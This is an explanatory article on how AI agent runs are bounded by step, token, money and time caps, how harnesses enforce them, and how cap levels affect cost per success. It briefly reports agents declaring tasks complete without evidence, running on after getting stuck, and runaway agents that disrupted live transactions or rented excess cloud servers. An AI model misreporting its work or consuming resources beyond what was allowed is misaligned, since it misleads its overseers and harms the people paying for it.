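# Step limits, token budgets and budget-aware stopping in AI agents

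## How an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a response, which may include requests to run a command, open a file or search the web (tool calls). A surrounding program, the harness, carries out those requests and returns the results, and the model reads them and responds again. One pass through this loop is a step, and everything from the first prompt to the last response is a run. The loop isn't guaranteed to stop. It can continue for hundreds of steps, and each one takes time and money, so developers set a budget, which limits how many steps, tool calls or tokens a run may use, how long it may last, or how much it may cost. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and most providers bill by them. Some developers also show the agent how much of its budget remains, or train it to finish within a budget.

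### One run in five units

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how a coding agent handles a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The steps and tool calls below come from that example, but the token counts and times are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | What happens | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
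|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs the tests; three fail | 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 45 |
| 2 | It reads the source file and the test file | 2 | 12,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 3 | It edits the source and reruns the tests; all pass | 2 | 20,000 | 500 | 45 |
| 4 | It reports the fix and requests no tool, so the loop ends | 0 | 21,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | | 5 | 63,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Even the number of steps in the run depends on the definition used. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn", so the run has four turns, but its optional cap on turns counts only the three with tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final reply, so by that definition the run is a single turn.

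The input column grows because the harness sends the entire transcript again at every step. The finished transcript is 21,500 tokens long, but the model has processed 65,000. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* steps require *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With *p* at 10,000 and *d* at 3,000, a run of 50 steps takes about 4.2 million input tokens and a run of 100 steps about 15.9 million, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the tokens. In a long run, the prompt may also outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary.

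Token budgets also differ in which tokens they count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts only the tokens an agent generates, which here would be 2,000. A budget of 10,000 tokens would be more than enough by that count, but it would not cover the first step if input tokens were included.

The cost of a run depends on the type of tokens it uses as well as the number. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and providers steeply discount any opening part of the prompt that they have already processed, a practice known as caching. The website Amplifying lists October 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 of $2 per million new input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At these prices, the run above would cost 14.6 cents without caching and 6.6 cents with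 it, because 42,000 of its input tokens qualify for the discount. The lower figure excludes any fee for writing to the cache.

Real repairs are usually longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one run on a bug in the astronomy library astropy. The model planned at step 1, wrote a script to reproduce the bug at step 10, was still running tests at step 28 and called a tool named "finish" at step 31. Across 500 such tasks, cached input was the largest item in both tokens and dollars at every phase of the work, despite its low price. Total tokens varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

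Using fewer tokens does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. In a comparison of seven agent systems, *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that the one that used the most tokens was not the most expensive, because of caching.

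Tools can take up more of a run's elapsed time than text generation does. In the table, the test suite accounts for 80 of the 100 seconds. If each test run took ten minutes, the whole run would last over twenty minutes and no other column would change. For every model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools used most of the elapsed time, between 54% and 73%. The time per call also depends on the tool. In *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses recorded use of OpenAI's Codex, 184,000 calls to the tool that starts shell commands took 97.8 hours in total, or about 2 seconds each, while 61,000 calls to the tool that sends input to a running program took 314.6 hours, or about 19 seconds each. Speed varies between products too. In preliminary tests for *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness worked for a mean of 85 minutes on programs that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness worked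 on for a mean of 17.5 minutes. That gap reflects the combined effect of model, harness and server speed.

### Three ways to end

The run on auth.ts ended because the agent declared itself finished. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, a response without a tool call does this. Other harnesses require an explicit action, such as the "finish" call in the astropy run. A run can also end because the environment ends it, as when an agent in a simulated world completes its mission and the simulation closes. Or the run reaches a limit. Lamb and colleagues write the step at which a run stops as the earliest of these three moments:

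$$\tau = \min(\tau_{\text{agent}},\ \tau_{\text{env}},\ T_{\max})$$

Here τ (tau) is the stopping time, counted in steps. τ_agent is the first step at which the agent takes its stopping action, τ_env is the first step at which the environment ends the run, and T_max is the maximum number of steps the harness allows. If the agent or the environment never ends the run, the corresponding time is infinite. In the run above, τ_agent is 4 and τ_env is infinite, so with a T_max of 30 the run stops at step 4. With a T_max of 2, it stops at step 2, before the edit, and the three tests still fail.

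The same formula works for budgets in other units if T_max is replaced with the last step that fits in the budget. The run starts with a budget *B*, and after each step the harness subtracts what the step used: one for a step budget, the number of calls for a tool-call budget, and so on. A strict harness halts before the first step that would use more than what is left. With a budget of four tool calls, the example run has one call left after step 2 and ends there because step 3 needs two. A cap of 10 cents doesn't affect the run with caching. Without caching, the first three steps use 9.9 cents and the harness blocks the fourth, so the files contain a working fix but there is no closing message.

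Harnesses differ in how they handle a reply without a tool call. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents in a harness where such a reply only uses up a step, and three in a row count as hitting a limit. The message that ended the auth.ts run would not have ended it in that harness.

Published results often omit which of the three moments came first, though it matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and reports that, in one part of the data, the harness rather than any agent ended nearly half of the runs. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) objects to findings such as "agents with shorter runs succeed more often", because a short run may result from efficient search, a harness that enforces early stopping, or a low step limit.

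A hard cap is a budget that the harness or platform enforces regardless of what the model does. An advisory budget is shown to the model, often with a running countdown, but not enforced. Many systems use both. Because a hard cap keeps every run within budget, such runs are no evidence that the agent can keep to a budget by itself. To measure that, Lamb and colleagues remove the cutoff and record compliance, the share of runs that still end within the stated budget. They let agents continue to 40 or 50 steps, well past the largest training budget of 29, so that they can observe overruns.

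A run is truncated when a limit ends it and terminated when the agent or the task ends it. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, where their meanings are slightly different. In *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Gymnasium, a time limit causes termination if it belongs to the task and the agent can see the remaining time. Only a limit from outside the task causes truncation. The distinction affects what a program learns, because a finished task has no future reward to estimate, but a run interrupted by a timer might still have earned some. Many programmers missed this distinction, and in July 2022 the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* found that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on one standard algorithm handled the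 two cases correctly.

### Stopping too soon and running on

A stopping rule can end a run when the budget allowed more work that would probably have helped, or let it continue when more work would add little or nothing. Chen and colleagues call these errors premature handoff and over-persistence. *BAGEN* (2026) uses the terms "false abort", for stopping a run that would have succeeded, and "false continue", for failing to stop one that ends in failure. *BAGEN*'s terms don't cover the "termination miss" described in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), in which the agent keeps acting after it has given its final answer.

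The tokens, money and time an agent uses by running longer are usually small compared with the value of a solved task, which is lost if the agent stops too soon. If a solution is worth $5 and ten more steps cost 20 cents, continuing is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points. This is a reason to let the agent continue, but only while more steps still improve its chance of success.

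Agents sometimes keep running after the work is done. For *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs and later tried each version on the benchmark's hidden tests. In the median solved run of the model Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, the first correct version appeared at step 30 and the run ended at step 48. For Laguna-XS.2, the figures were 38 and 95. Across the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct version. Agents spent most of these later steps running tests and rereading code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct version, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

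Those percentages are an upper bound on what better stopping could save, because the agent cannot see the hidden tests and some of the checking is what a careful programmer would do. Stopping after the first edit is not safe either. The first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that eventually reached a correct version in the most favourable setting, and in 38% in the least favourable.

In other runs, the chance of success cannot rise because the agent is stuck. Chen and colleagues took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only, so that in many cases the agent could make progress only with outside help. In those cases, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to establish this, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of the runs continued until they had used all 80 steps or hit the harness's other limit. Giving the agents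 a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that ended this way from 34.0% to 6.7%, but it also led to a few premature handoffs on tasks where a retry would have worked.

Guarding against early stopping also takes extra turns and tokens, though the increase can be small. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) starts agents from a half-finished state and checks whether they declare success without evidence that the task is complete. An ordinary controller let them do so in 40 of 66 runs. A rule that accepts a stop only with such evidence reduced this to zero and added an average of 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run.

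A long run may just be what the task required, so length alone doesn't show that an agent is running on. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared different agents on the same task, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

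### How training scores a run

Developers can also use training, mostly reinforcement learning, to change when an agent stops. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's policy, which is its rule for choosing the next action given the task and the run so far. A rollout is one complete recorded run under that policy. In the simplest setup, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the run, 1 if the final result passes the checks and 0 if it does not.

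Many current methods then compare rollouts of the same task with one another. The best known is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, what counts is how an attempt does relative to its peers, so the method needs many attempts per task. Lamb and colleagues use eight. Each rollout *i* receives an advantage:

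$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r_i* is its reward, *r̄* the average reward of the group and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.375 and σ is about 0.48, so each success gets +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Training makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with a negative one less likely. One number applies to every token the agent wrote, including those with which it decided to stop. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

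The original method also averages over the length of each rollout, which can encourage failed rollouts to grow longer. A failure of 20,000 tokens carries the same total penalty as one of 2,000, so each token receives a tenth of the penalty. Lamb and colleagues therefore use Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both this averaging and the division by σ.

When the reward is 0 or 1, each version gives a 4-step solution the same advantage as a 40-step one. Any pressure to finish sooner has to come from a limit that cuts off long rollouts or from a reward that depends on the budget.

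## Hard caps on steps, cost and time

Developers who set a hard cap choose what counts toward it, which program keeps the total, when that program checks the total against the limit, and what happens to unfinished work. These choices determine how far a run can exceed its cap and whether a stopped run produces anything useful for the money spent.

### What goes into the total

Steps are the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets developers run the loop behind the company's coding agent in their own programs, can cap the number of steps that include tool calls. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, have similar settings. But the cost of a step varies widely. Microsoft, describing its TokenOps system for controlling what agents spend, points out that a task might loop three times or thirty, and that one step with a lot of reasoning can use thousands of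 tokens.

Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, describes ceilings on tokens, money and time, which developers can combine. The token ceiling covers all input and output over the run, including the transcript resent at each step, so an agent reaches it sooner than its size suggests. Docker's sample configuration allows 100,000 tokens, which an agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 3,000 tokens per step would exceed on its sixth step.

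A cap in dollars requires a price for every model the agent uses, and a model on a company's own servers may not have one. In that case, Docker's software adds nothing to the total and shows a warning, so a run that uses only such a model never reaches its cap unless the developer enters a price by hand. Anthropic is stricter in Managed Agents, a service in which it hosts the agent's loop. Avilla (2026) explains in *Budgets* that the service won't start a session with a budget if any model the session could use lacks a public list price. The service also ignores negotiated discounts, so a session reaches its cap no later than the customer's actual token charges do. The cap covers only model tokens, so it excludes the cost of any server the agent rents.

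Docker measures time as the sum of the agents' working periods, so a two-minute limit doesn't run out while they wait for the user.

A cap also needs a rule for when its counter resets. Docker's totals accumulate across all the user's messages in a session, because a 50-cent cap that reset with each message wouldn't limit the session's total cost. Anthropic's step cap is looser. If the user's next message is already waiting when the agent hits the cap, the SDK handles that message with a new count.

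### Where the counter sits

The Agent SDK and Docker's software keep the count inside the agent's own loop, where the program can track every step, tool call and subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of the work). This is harder when a run spreads over several programs. Microsoft's test bench ran a research agent and a summarising agent in separate processes, with a $2 cap on the whole run. Each process kept its own total in memory and started from zero, so together the two agents could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the total into one shared ledger. Docker avoids the same problem by having all agents that name the same budget share a single allowance. Otherwise, a run could increase its allowance by starting more subagents.

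The counter can also sit in a gateway, a server that passes requests from agents to model providers and can refuse them. Developers then don't need to change the agent's loop. Microsoft objects that most gateways keep their totals per request, user or access key, so they can't tell which requests belong to the same run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the manual page for one such gateway, describes a partial solution in which the agent sends a session ID with each call and the gateway tracks the number of calls and dollars spent for each ID. The gateway can't count a call without an ID towards either limit, so operators can have it reject those calls. By default, its counters expire after an hour, and a session that outlives its counter gets a fresh allowance.

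The account with the cloud or model provider is the farthest place from the agent where a limit can be set. A limit there can cover rented servers and storage as well as tokens, but it doesn't separate one run from another, and the billing data may be hours old. A limit at any level works only if the agent can't edit it.

### Why runs overshoot

LiteLLM's gateway adds a call's cost to the total after the provider answers, and checks the total before forwarding the next call. Anthropic's Managed Agents and Docker's software also check between requests or steps. A request that exceeds the limit therefore still finishes, and the next one fails.

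In the auth.ts run without caching, a strict harness with a 10-cent cap blocked the fourth step. A check that only compares past spending with the cap would let that step start, because the run had spent 9.9 cents. The step costs 4.7 cents, so the run would end at 14.6 cents, 46% over its cap, but it would deliver its closing message.

When one agent makes one request at a time, spending can exceed the cap by at most the cost of the last request. This hardly matters with a large cap. The error message in LiteLLM's manual shows $5.0032 spent against a $5.00 cap, which is less than 0.1% over. Docker's example shows 3.12 cents spent against a 3-cent cap, or 4% over. Requests cost more as the transcript grows, so the overshoot tends to be larger late in a long run.

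Time limits can overshoot by more, because a single tool call may last many minutes. Docker's software doesn't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. Suppose each run of the tests for auth.ts took ten minutes and the developer set the 15-minute limit that Docker suggests for an unattended job. Reading the files and running the tests once would take just over ten minutes, so the check would allow the edit and the second test run. That test run would finish after about 20 minutes, and the software would then stop the agent five minutes late and without a closing message. A harness could kill the tests at 15 minutes, but then nobody would know whether the fix worked.

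Parallel requests make the excess larger. If a run has 50 cents left and ten subagents each start a 20-cent request at the same moment, all ten pass the check, and the run ends up $1.50 over. A shared ledger doesn't prevent this by itself, because it doesn't yet include any of the ten costs. The Agent SDK limits the excess afterwards by starting no new subagents once spending reaches the cap and stopping those still working in the background. TokenOps can also limit how many calls are in progress at once, and therefore how many can cross the cap together.

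The alternative is to set the money aside before sending the request. Let *C* be the cap, *S* the amount spent so far, *R* the sum reserved for requests still in progress and *w* the most that the next request could cost. The two rules for starting a request are then:

$$\text{check after spending: } S < C \qquad\qquad \text{reserve first: } S + R + w \le C$$

When a request finishes, the program replaces its reservation with the actual cost. If *w* really is an upper bound, spending never exceeds the cap. In the example with ten subagents and requests of at most 20 cents, the first two would reserve 40 of the remaining 50 cents, and the third would have to wait or fail.

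The drawback is that *w* is often far above the real cost. A harness can count the input tokens before it sends a request, but it can't count the output tokens in advance, so it has to assume the longest answer it allows. If the auth.ts run had a cap of 15 cents and allowed answers of up to 8,000 tokens, 5.1 cents would remain after three steps. The input for the closing step costs 4.2 cents and the longest possible answer another 8, so the harness would block the step, even though it would actually have cost only 4.7 cents. The harness could instead limit the answer to 900 tokens, the most that the 0.9 cents left after the input can buy. The closing message has 500 tokens, so it would fit, but a message of more than 900 would be cut off.

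Before each call, TokenOps compares the worst-case cost with the remaining budget and, if the call could exceed it, either shortens the permitted output or halts the run. When agents run in separate processes, a strict check has to read the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. By default, TokenOps therefore reads a local copy and corrects it after the call, so two processes can still briefly try to spend the same remaining money. Docker checks between steps to avoid slowing the model's output, and advises developers to set the limit somewhat below the amount they must not exceed.

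### What happens at the limit

All four systems leave spending uncapped unless a developer or operator sets a limit, and they end a capped run in different ways.

| System | What it can cap | Default | When the run reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent SDK (Anthropic) | Steps with tool calls, dollars | No limit | Returns an error without a final answer; the developer can resume the session |
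| Managed Agents (Avilla) | Dollars | No limit, and no way to add one later | Pauses the session until someone raises or removes the cap |
| Docker's agent software (Docker) | Dollars, tokens, working time | No budget | Stops the run and names the setting that stopped it |
| LiteLLM gateway (LiteLLM) | Model calls and dollars per session | No cap until the operator sets one | Refuses further calls with error 429 |

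When an agent stops with an error, the program that called it has to decide what to do next. The Agent SDK's error result includes the cost and a session ID but no final text, and a script that doesn't catch the error will crash. LiteLLM refuses requests with the code 429, the standard web response for "too many requests". Client software often waits and retries after a 429 because the server may only be busy, but retrying is useless once the budget is spent.

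When an agent has spent its budget, Docker's software ends the run without offering to continue, and a developer who wants a higher limit has to edit the configuration. The software does offer to continue when a run reaches the separate cap on iterations. The reasoning is that someone set the money limit on purpose and shouldn't be able to dismiss it with a click. Docker's evaluation tool doesn't count a budget stop as a failure. It records the stop separately from the test result, and the sample record in the documentation shows a run that exceeded its budget and passed. Researchers who record both can tell a run that failed from one that a limit cut off after the work was done.

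Managed Agents pauses instead. Avilla demonstrates this with an agent told to research software-monitoring companies, write a brief on the market, and continue until it was confident the brief was complete. Avilla deliberately set the cap far too low, at 10 cents. The session stopped after 13.7 seconds of activity and 11 tool calls, at least ten of them web searches, and had cost $0.12. The agent had not written the brief or a message to the user.

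Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the session resumed where it had stopped, without a new instruction. The agent ran many more searches, read web pages, wrote the brief and finished at a total cost of $1.83, about 18 times the original cap. The pause at $0.12 had preserved the conversation, the files and ten sets of search results. If the service had killed the session instead, the customer would have paid for those results and received no brief.

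The service lets a customer raise or lower a session's cap at any time, but only to a figure above what the session has already spent. A cap can't be restored once removed, or added to a session that started without one. Customers with many sessions can have the service notify another program when a session reaches its cap, and that program can then raise the cap or leave it in place. If the program always raises it, the cap no longer limits the session. Anthropic's "task budgets" are a different feature and are only advisory.

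The Agent SDK can also resume a session by restoring the full conversation from the session ID. It then sends the transcript back to the model as input. If the transcript is no longer in the provider's cache, the provider charges full price for all of it on the first resumed step.

Developers who need some answer from every run can have the harness make one last model call near the limit, telling the model to answer with what it has. The harness can also withhold the tools so that the model can only return text. This works for research or customer questions, where a partial answer may be useful. It is less suited to repairing code, because a summary doesn't fix the tests that still fail. In Avilla's example, the agent had probably not yet opened a page when the run paused, so a forced answer at that point would have been based on search results alone.

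The harness also has to reserve money for the last call. When about 80% of the budget is spent, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and inserts the instruction "answer from what you have". If the agent carries on, the system shortens the output of the next call, then halts the run and refuses every further call until an operator intervenes. A fixed share is a rough way to set the reserve. In the auth.ts run without caching, the closing message took 32% of the total cost, so a 20% reserve would not have covered it at the same model's prices.

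Microsoft tested the whole set of controls in 27 trials on two open-source agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. Average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. The comparison was with no controls, so the trials don't separate the effects of the early instruction, the cheaper model and the halts. They also don't establish that the answers were right, and Microsoft stresses that a cost cap does not measure whether an answer is correct.

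### Runaway bills

In September 2026, the trade press reported that a single agent had run up a cloud bill of about $50,000. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security arm. Pogorelec (2026) covers it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company had an agent looking for discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The incident involved no attacker and began when the agent came upon a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

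Those figures work out at roughly $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. At that rate, a $100 cap checked before each call would have ended the run within ten seconds, after about 30 calls. A cap on model tokens might not have stopped it. At the prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 quoted earlier, $3.30 buys about 1.65 million tokens of new input, which is a lot for one request. The agent may have been paying for some other service, in which case only a cap that included that service would have stopped the run.

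According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account in May 2026 and asked it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, then reapplied its setup template several times, which duplicated the whole installation. The owner noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the hobbyist community estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

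Here the money went on rented servers, which keep costing money after the agent stops. A cap on the agent's steps or tokens would at best have prevented some of the duplicates, so the limit had to be in the cloud account. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends rules that prevent an agent's account from renting expensive types of server.

### Alerts are not caps

An alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold, but spending continues until somebody reads the message and acts. If the alert arrives at night, that may not happen until the recipient wakes up. In the accounting agent's case, even someone who read an alert promptly would have had less than an hour to act.

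Cloud alerts are often late as well. The billing data AWS shows customers can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use, and its budget tool relies on that data. The tool can also trigger actions, such as blocking further purchases, but these may come after the money is spent, so they don't work as a hard cap. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models. With billing data up to a day old, a budget action might not have stopped those charges in time.

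Schmidt suggests watching for the purchase itself. AWS logs the launch of a server within minutes, although the cost takes up to a day to appear in the billing data. An alert on the launch gives the owner a chance to intervene while the bill is still small, but it doesn't stop the spending, so someone has to be there to respond.

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that every service that bills by use should have a monthly spending limit, on by default, after which it cuts the customer off and returns errors. Agents make it much easier for people, including those with little experience of cloud billing, to set up software that costs money. Willison considers warning emails inadequate because a faulty service can run up hundreds or thousands of dollars more in charges overnight. Customers who want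 no limit could tick a clearly worded box that makes them responsible for the charges.

Google Cloud introduced monthly caps on individual services in July 2026. In September, AWS announced that customers could set a monthly spending limit for a project, and that it would pause the project for the rest of the month once the limit was reached. At first, only a small number of customers had access. In both cases the customer has to set the limit, so neither is yet the default that Willison wants.

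Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want a working application to start returning errors when it reaches its budget. An online shop that goes down on its busiest day may lose more than the cap saves. He expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. This is a guess, and it is more plausible for a hobby project than for a hospital's booking system.

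The objection applies mainly to limits on a whole account or project, which shut down the healthy services along with the faulty one. A cap on a single run stops only that run. With a separate limit on the accounting agent, the company could have halted it in the first minute without affecting other services, and the live transactions it disrupted might have gone through. Halting one run can still do harm when customers depend on it, so TokenOps tries a cheaper model and a correcting instruction before halting a run. A business can leave its main application uncapped and still set a hard limit on every agent that runs unattended.

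## Choosing how high to set a limit

A low cap saves money on runs that would have failed anyway, but it also stops some that would have succeeded. The right cap depends on how long the agent's runs take and whether the developer can try again after a failure.

### The cost of a success

Let *T* be the step at which a run would succeed if nothing stopped it. For a run that would never succeed, *T* is infinite. With a cap of *c* steps, a run succeeds if *T* is at most *c*, and otherwise it fails after using all *c* steps. A developer who starts a new run after every failure needs 1/*P*(*T* ≤ *c*) runs on average to get one success. Two figures then describe each cap:

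$$\text{single-run success} = P(T \le c) \qquad\qquad \text{expected steps per success} = \frac{E[\min(T, c)]}{P(T \le c)}$$

Here *P* is a probability, *E* is an average over runs, and min(*T*, *c*) is the number of steps a run uses.

Suppose a run succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.3, at step 20 with probability 0.2 and at step 60 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never succeeds. With a cap of 20 steps, 30% of runs stop at step 10 and the other 70% use all 20 steps, so the average run takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 steps. Half of the runs succeed, so the agent uses an average of 34 steps per success.

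| Cap | Single-run success | Average steps per run | Expected steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 50% | 17 | 34.0 |
| 60 | 60% | 37 | 61.7 |

A developer who can retry pays least per success with the cap of 10. With only one attempt, the best cap depends on what each extra success costs and what a solution is worth. Raising the cap from 10 to 20 adds 7 steps to the average run and 20 percentage points to its chance of success, or 35 steps per extra success. Raising it from 20 to 60 adds 20 steps but only 10 points, or 200 steps per extra success. At 2 cents a step, that is $4 per extra success, so the cap of 60 is worth choosing over the cap of 20 only if a solution is worth more than $4.

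Counting steps understates how many tokens a high cap uses, because the input grows with every step. With the same starting prompt and growth per step as in the auth.ts example, the three caps use about 0.8, 1.2 and 5.3 million input tokens per success. The cap of 60 therefore uses almost seven times as many input tokens per success as the cap of 10, but less than twice as many steps. Caching narrows this gap in dollars.

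METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, expresses the same ratio in money and calls it cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular measured a similar figure on difficult hacking challenges, dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes at a range of budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed. It then rose, because the extra budget mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

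### When it pays to start again

In the worked example, a new run has a 30% chance of success within ten steps. A run that has already used ten steps without success has a 29% chance in the next ten (0.2 out of the remaining 0.7). Continuing is therefore almost as good as starting over, which is why caps of 10 and 20 use nearly the same number of steps per success. After step 20, continuing is much worse. Forty more steps give the old run a 20% chance of success, compared with a 76% chance that at least one of four new ten-step runs succeeds.

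This calculation assumes that retries are independent, so each new run has a 30% chance of success regardless of how the others went. Suppose instead that the outcome depends entirely on the task: 30% of tasks always take 10 steps, 20% always take 20, 10% always take 60, and the agent can never solve the rest. Single runs over many tasks would still produce the percentages in the table, but every run capped at 10 steps would fail on a task that needs 20. Six such runs would therefore solve only 30% of tasks, compared with 88% if the runs were independent.

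Real tasks are somewhere in between. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries at the same cap can only help with the mixed third. Developers need to run the same tasks several times to see this split. Without that information, a cap of 20 is safer than a cap of 10 in the worked example. It costs 2% more per success if retries are independent, but it solves 50% of tasks instead of 30% if they are not.

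The developer also has to be able to tell when a run has succeeded. With reliable tests, they can stop at the first run that passes. Without them, six runs may produce six different patches, all submitted as finished, and someone has to pick one. Retries also need a clean start, which is impossible if the first run has already emailed a customer.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied this problem in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* for programs that make random choices, take an unpredictable time to finish, and always give a correct answer when they do. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart every unfinished run after the same amount of time, chosen to minimise the ratio above. If the distribution is unknown, the program can use limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any unit. The expected total time is then longer than the best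 possible by at most a logarithmic factor. Both results require independent runs and answers that are certain to be right, and an agent may not meet either condition.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of splitting a token budget across several runs. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they compared one long run with up to ten shorter runs that had the same combined token budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it.

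At the largest budgets, ten runs solved more than a single run did on every benchmark. The gain was 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and 28 on HealthBench (medical advice), where the models answered without tools. It was much smaller where the agent used tools over many steps: 6 points on TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) and 3 each on SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics).

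On those three benchmarks, splitting the budget across ten runs began to beat a single run only near the largest budgets tested, for example between 23 and 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each of the ten runs had too few tokens to make progress. The comparison also favours splitting, because it assumes that somebody can tell which of the ten answers is right. Even so, three of the newest models solved less of FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. For work that takes many steps, these results are evidence against lowering the cap and relying on retries.

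### How long real runs are

A low cap does least harm when the long runs are mostly failures. Data on coding agents seem at first to fit that description. SWE-agent, an early coding agent from 2024, solved 22.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4, and its failed runs were 60% longer than its successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents it examined, including much stronger ones, by between 14% and 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* reports that failed runs also vary more in length.

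Hard tasks account for much of this difference. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that successful runs were longer than failed runs on the same task, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. A low cap therefore stops many runs that could have solved a hard task. Length is also a poor predictor of whether an individual run will succeed. An agent with Claude 4 Sonnet fixed one bug in the web framework Django with a single edit, in a run of 37 actions. An agent with GPT-4 took 36 actions on the same bug, made 28 syntax errors and failed.

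The gap is wider for small models that operate a computer through its screen. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that failed runs had 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for one model and 2.5 times for another. Failed runs also repeated the same actions more often, which suggests that many of the extra steps achieved nothing.

Other computer-use agents finish far below their cap. Tests of these agents typically allow 50 or 100 steps. When *OS-Symphony* (2026) ran its agent with GPT-5 and a limit of 100 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, most successes and most failures ended within 15 steps. Raising that agent's cap would do little, because the limit stopped few of its runs. Harder tasks take longer. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks have several related goals, runs averaged 55 steps and ranged from 5 to 149. A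 cap of 50 would stop many of these runs, though it would hardly affect the *OS-Symphony* agent on OSWorld.

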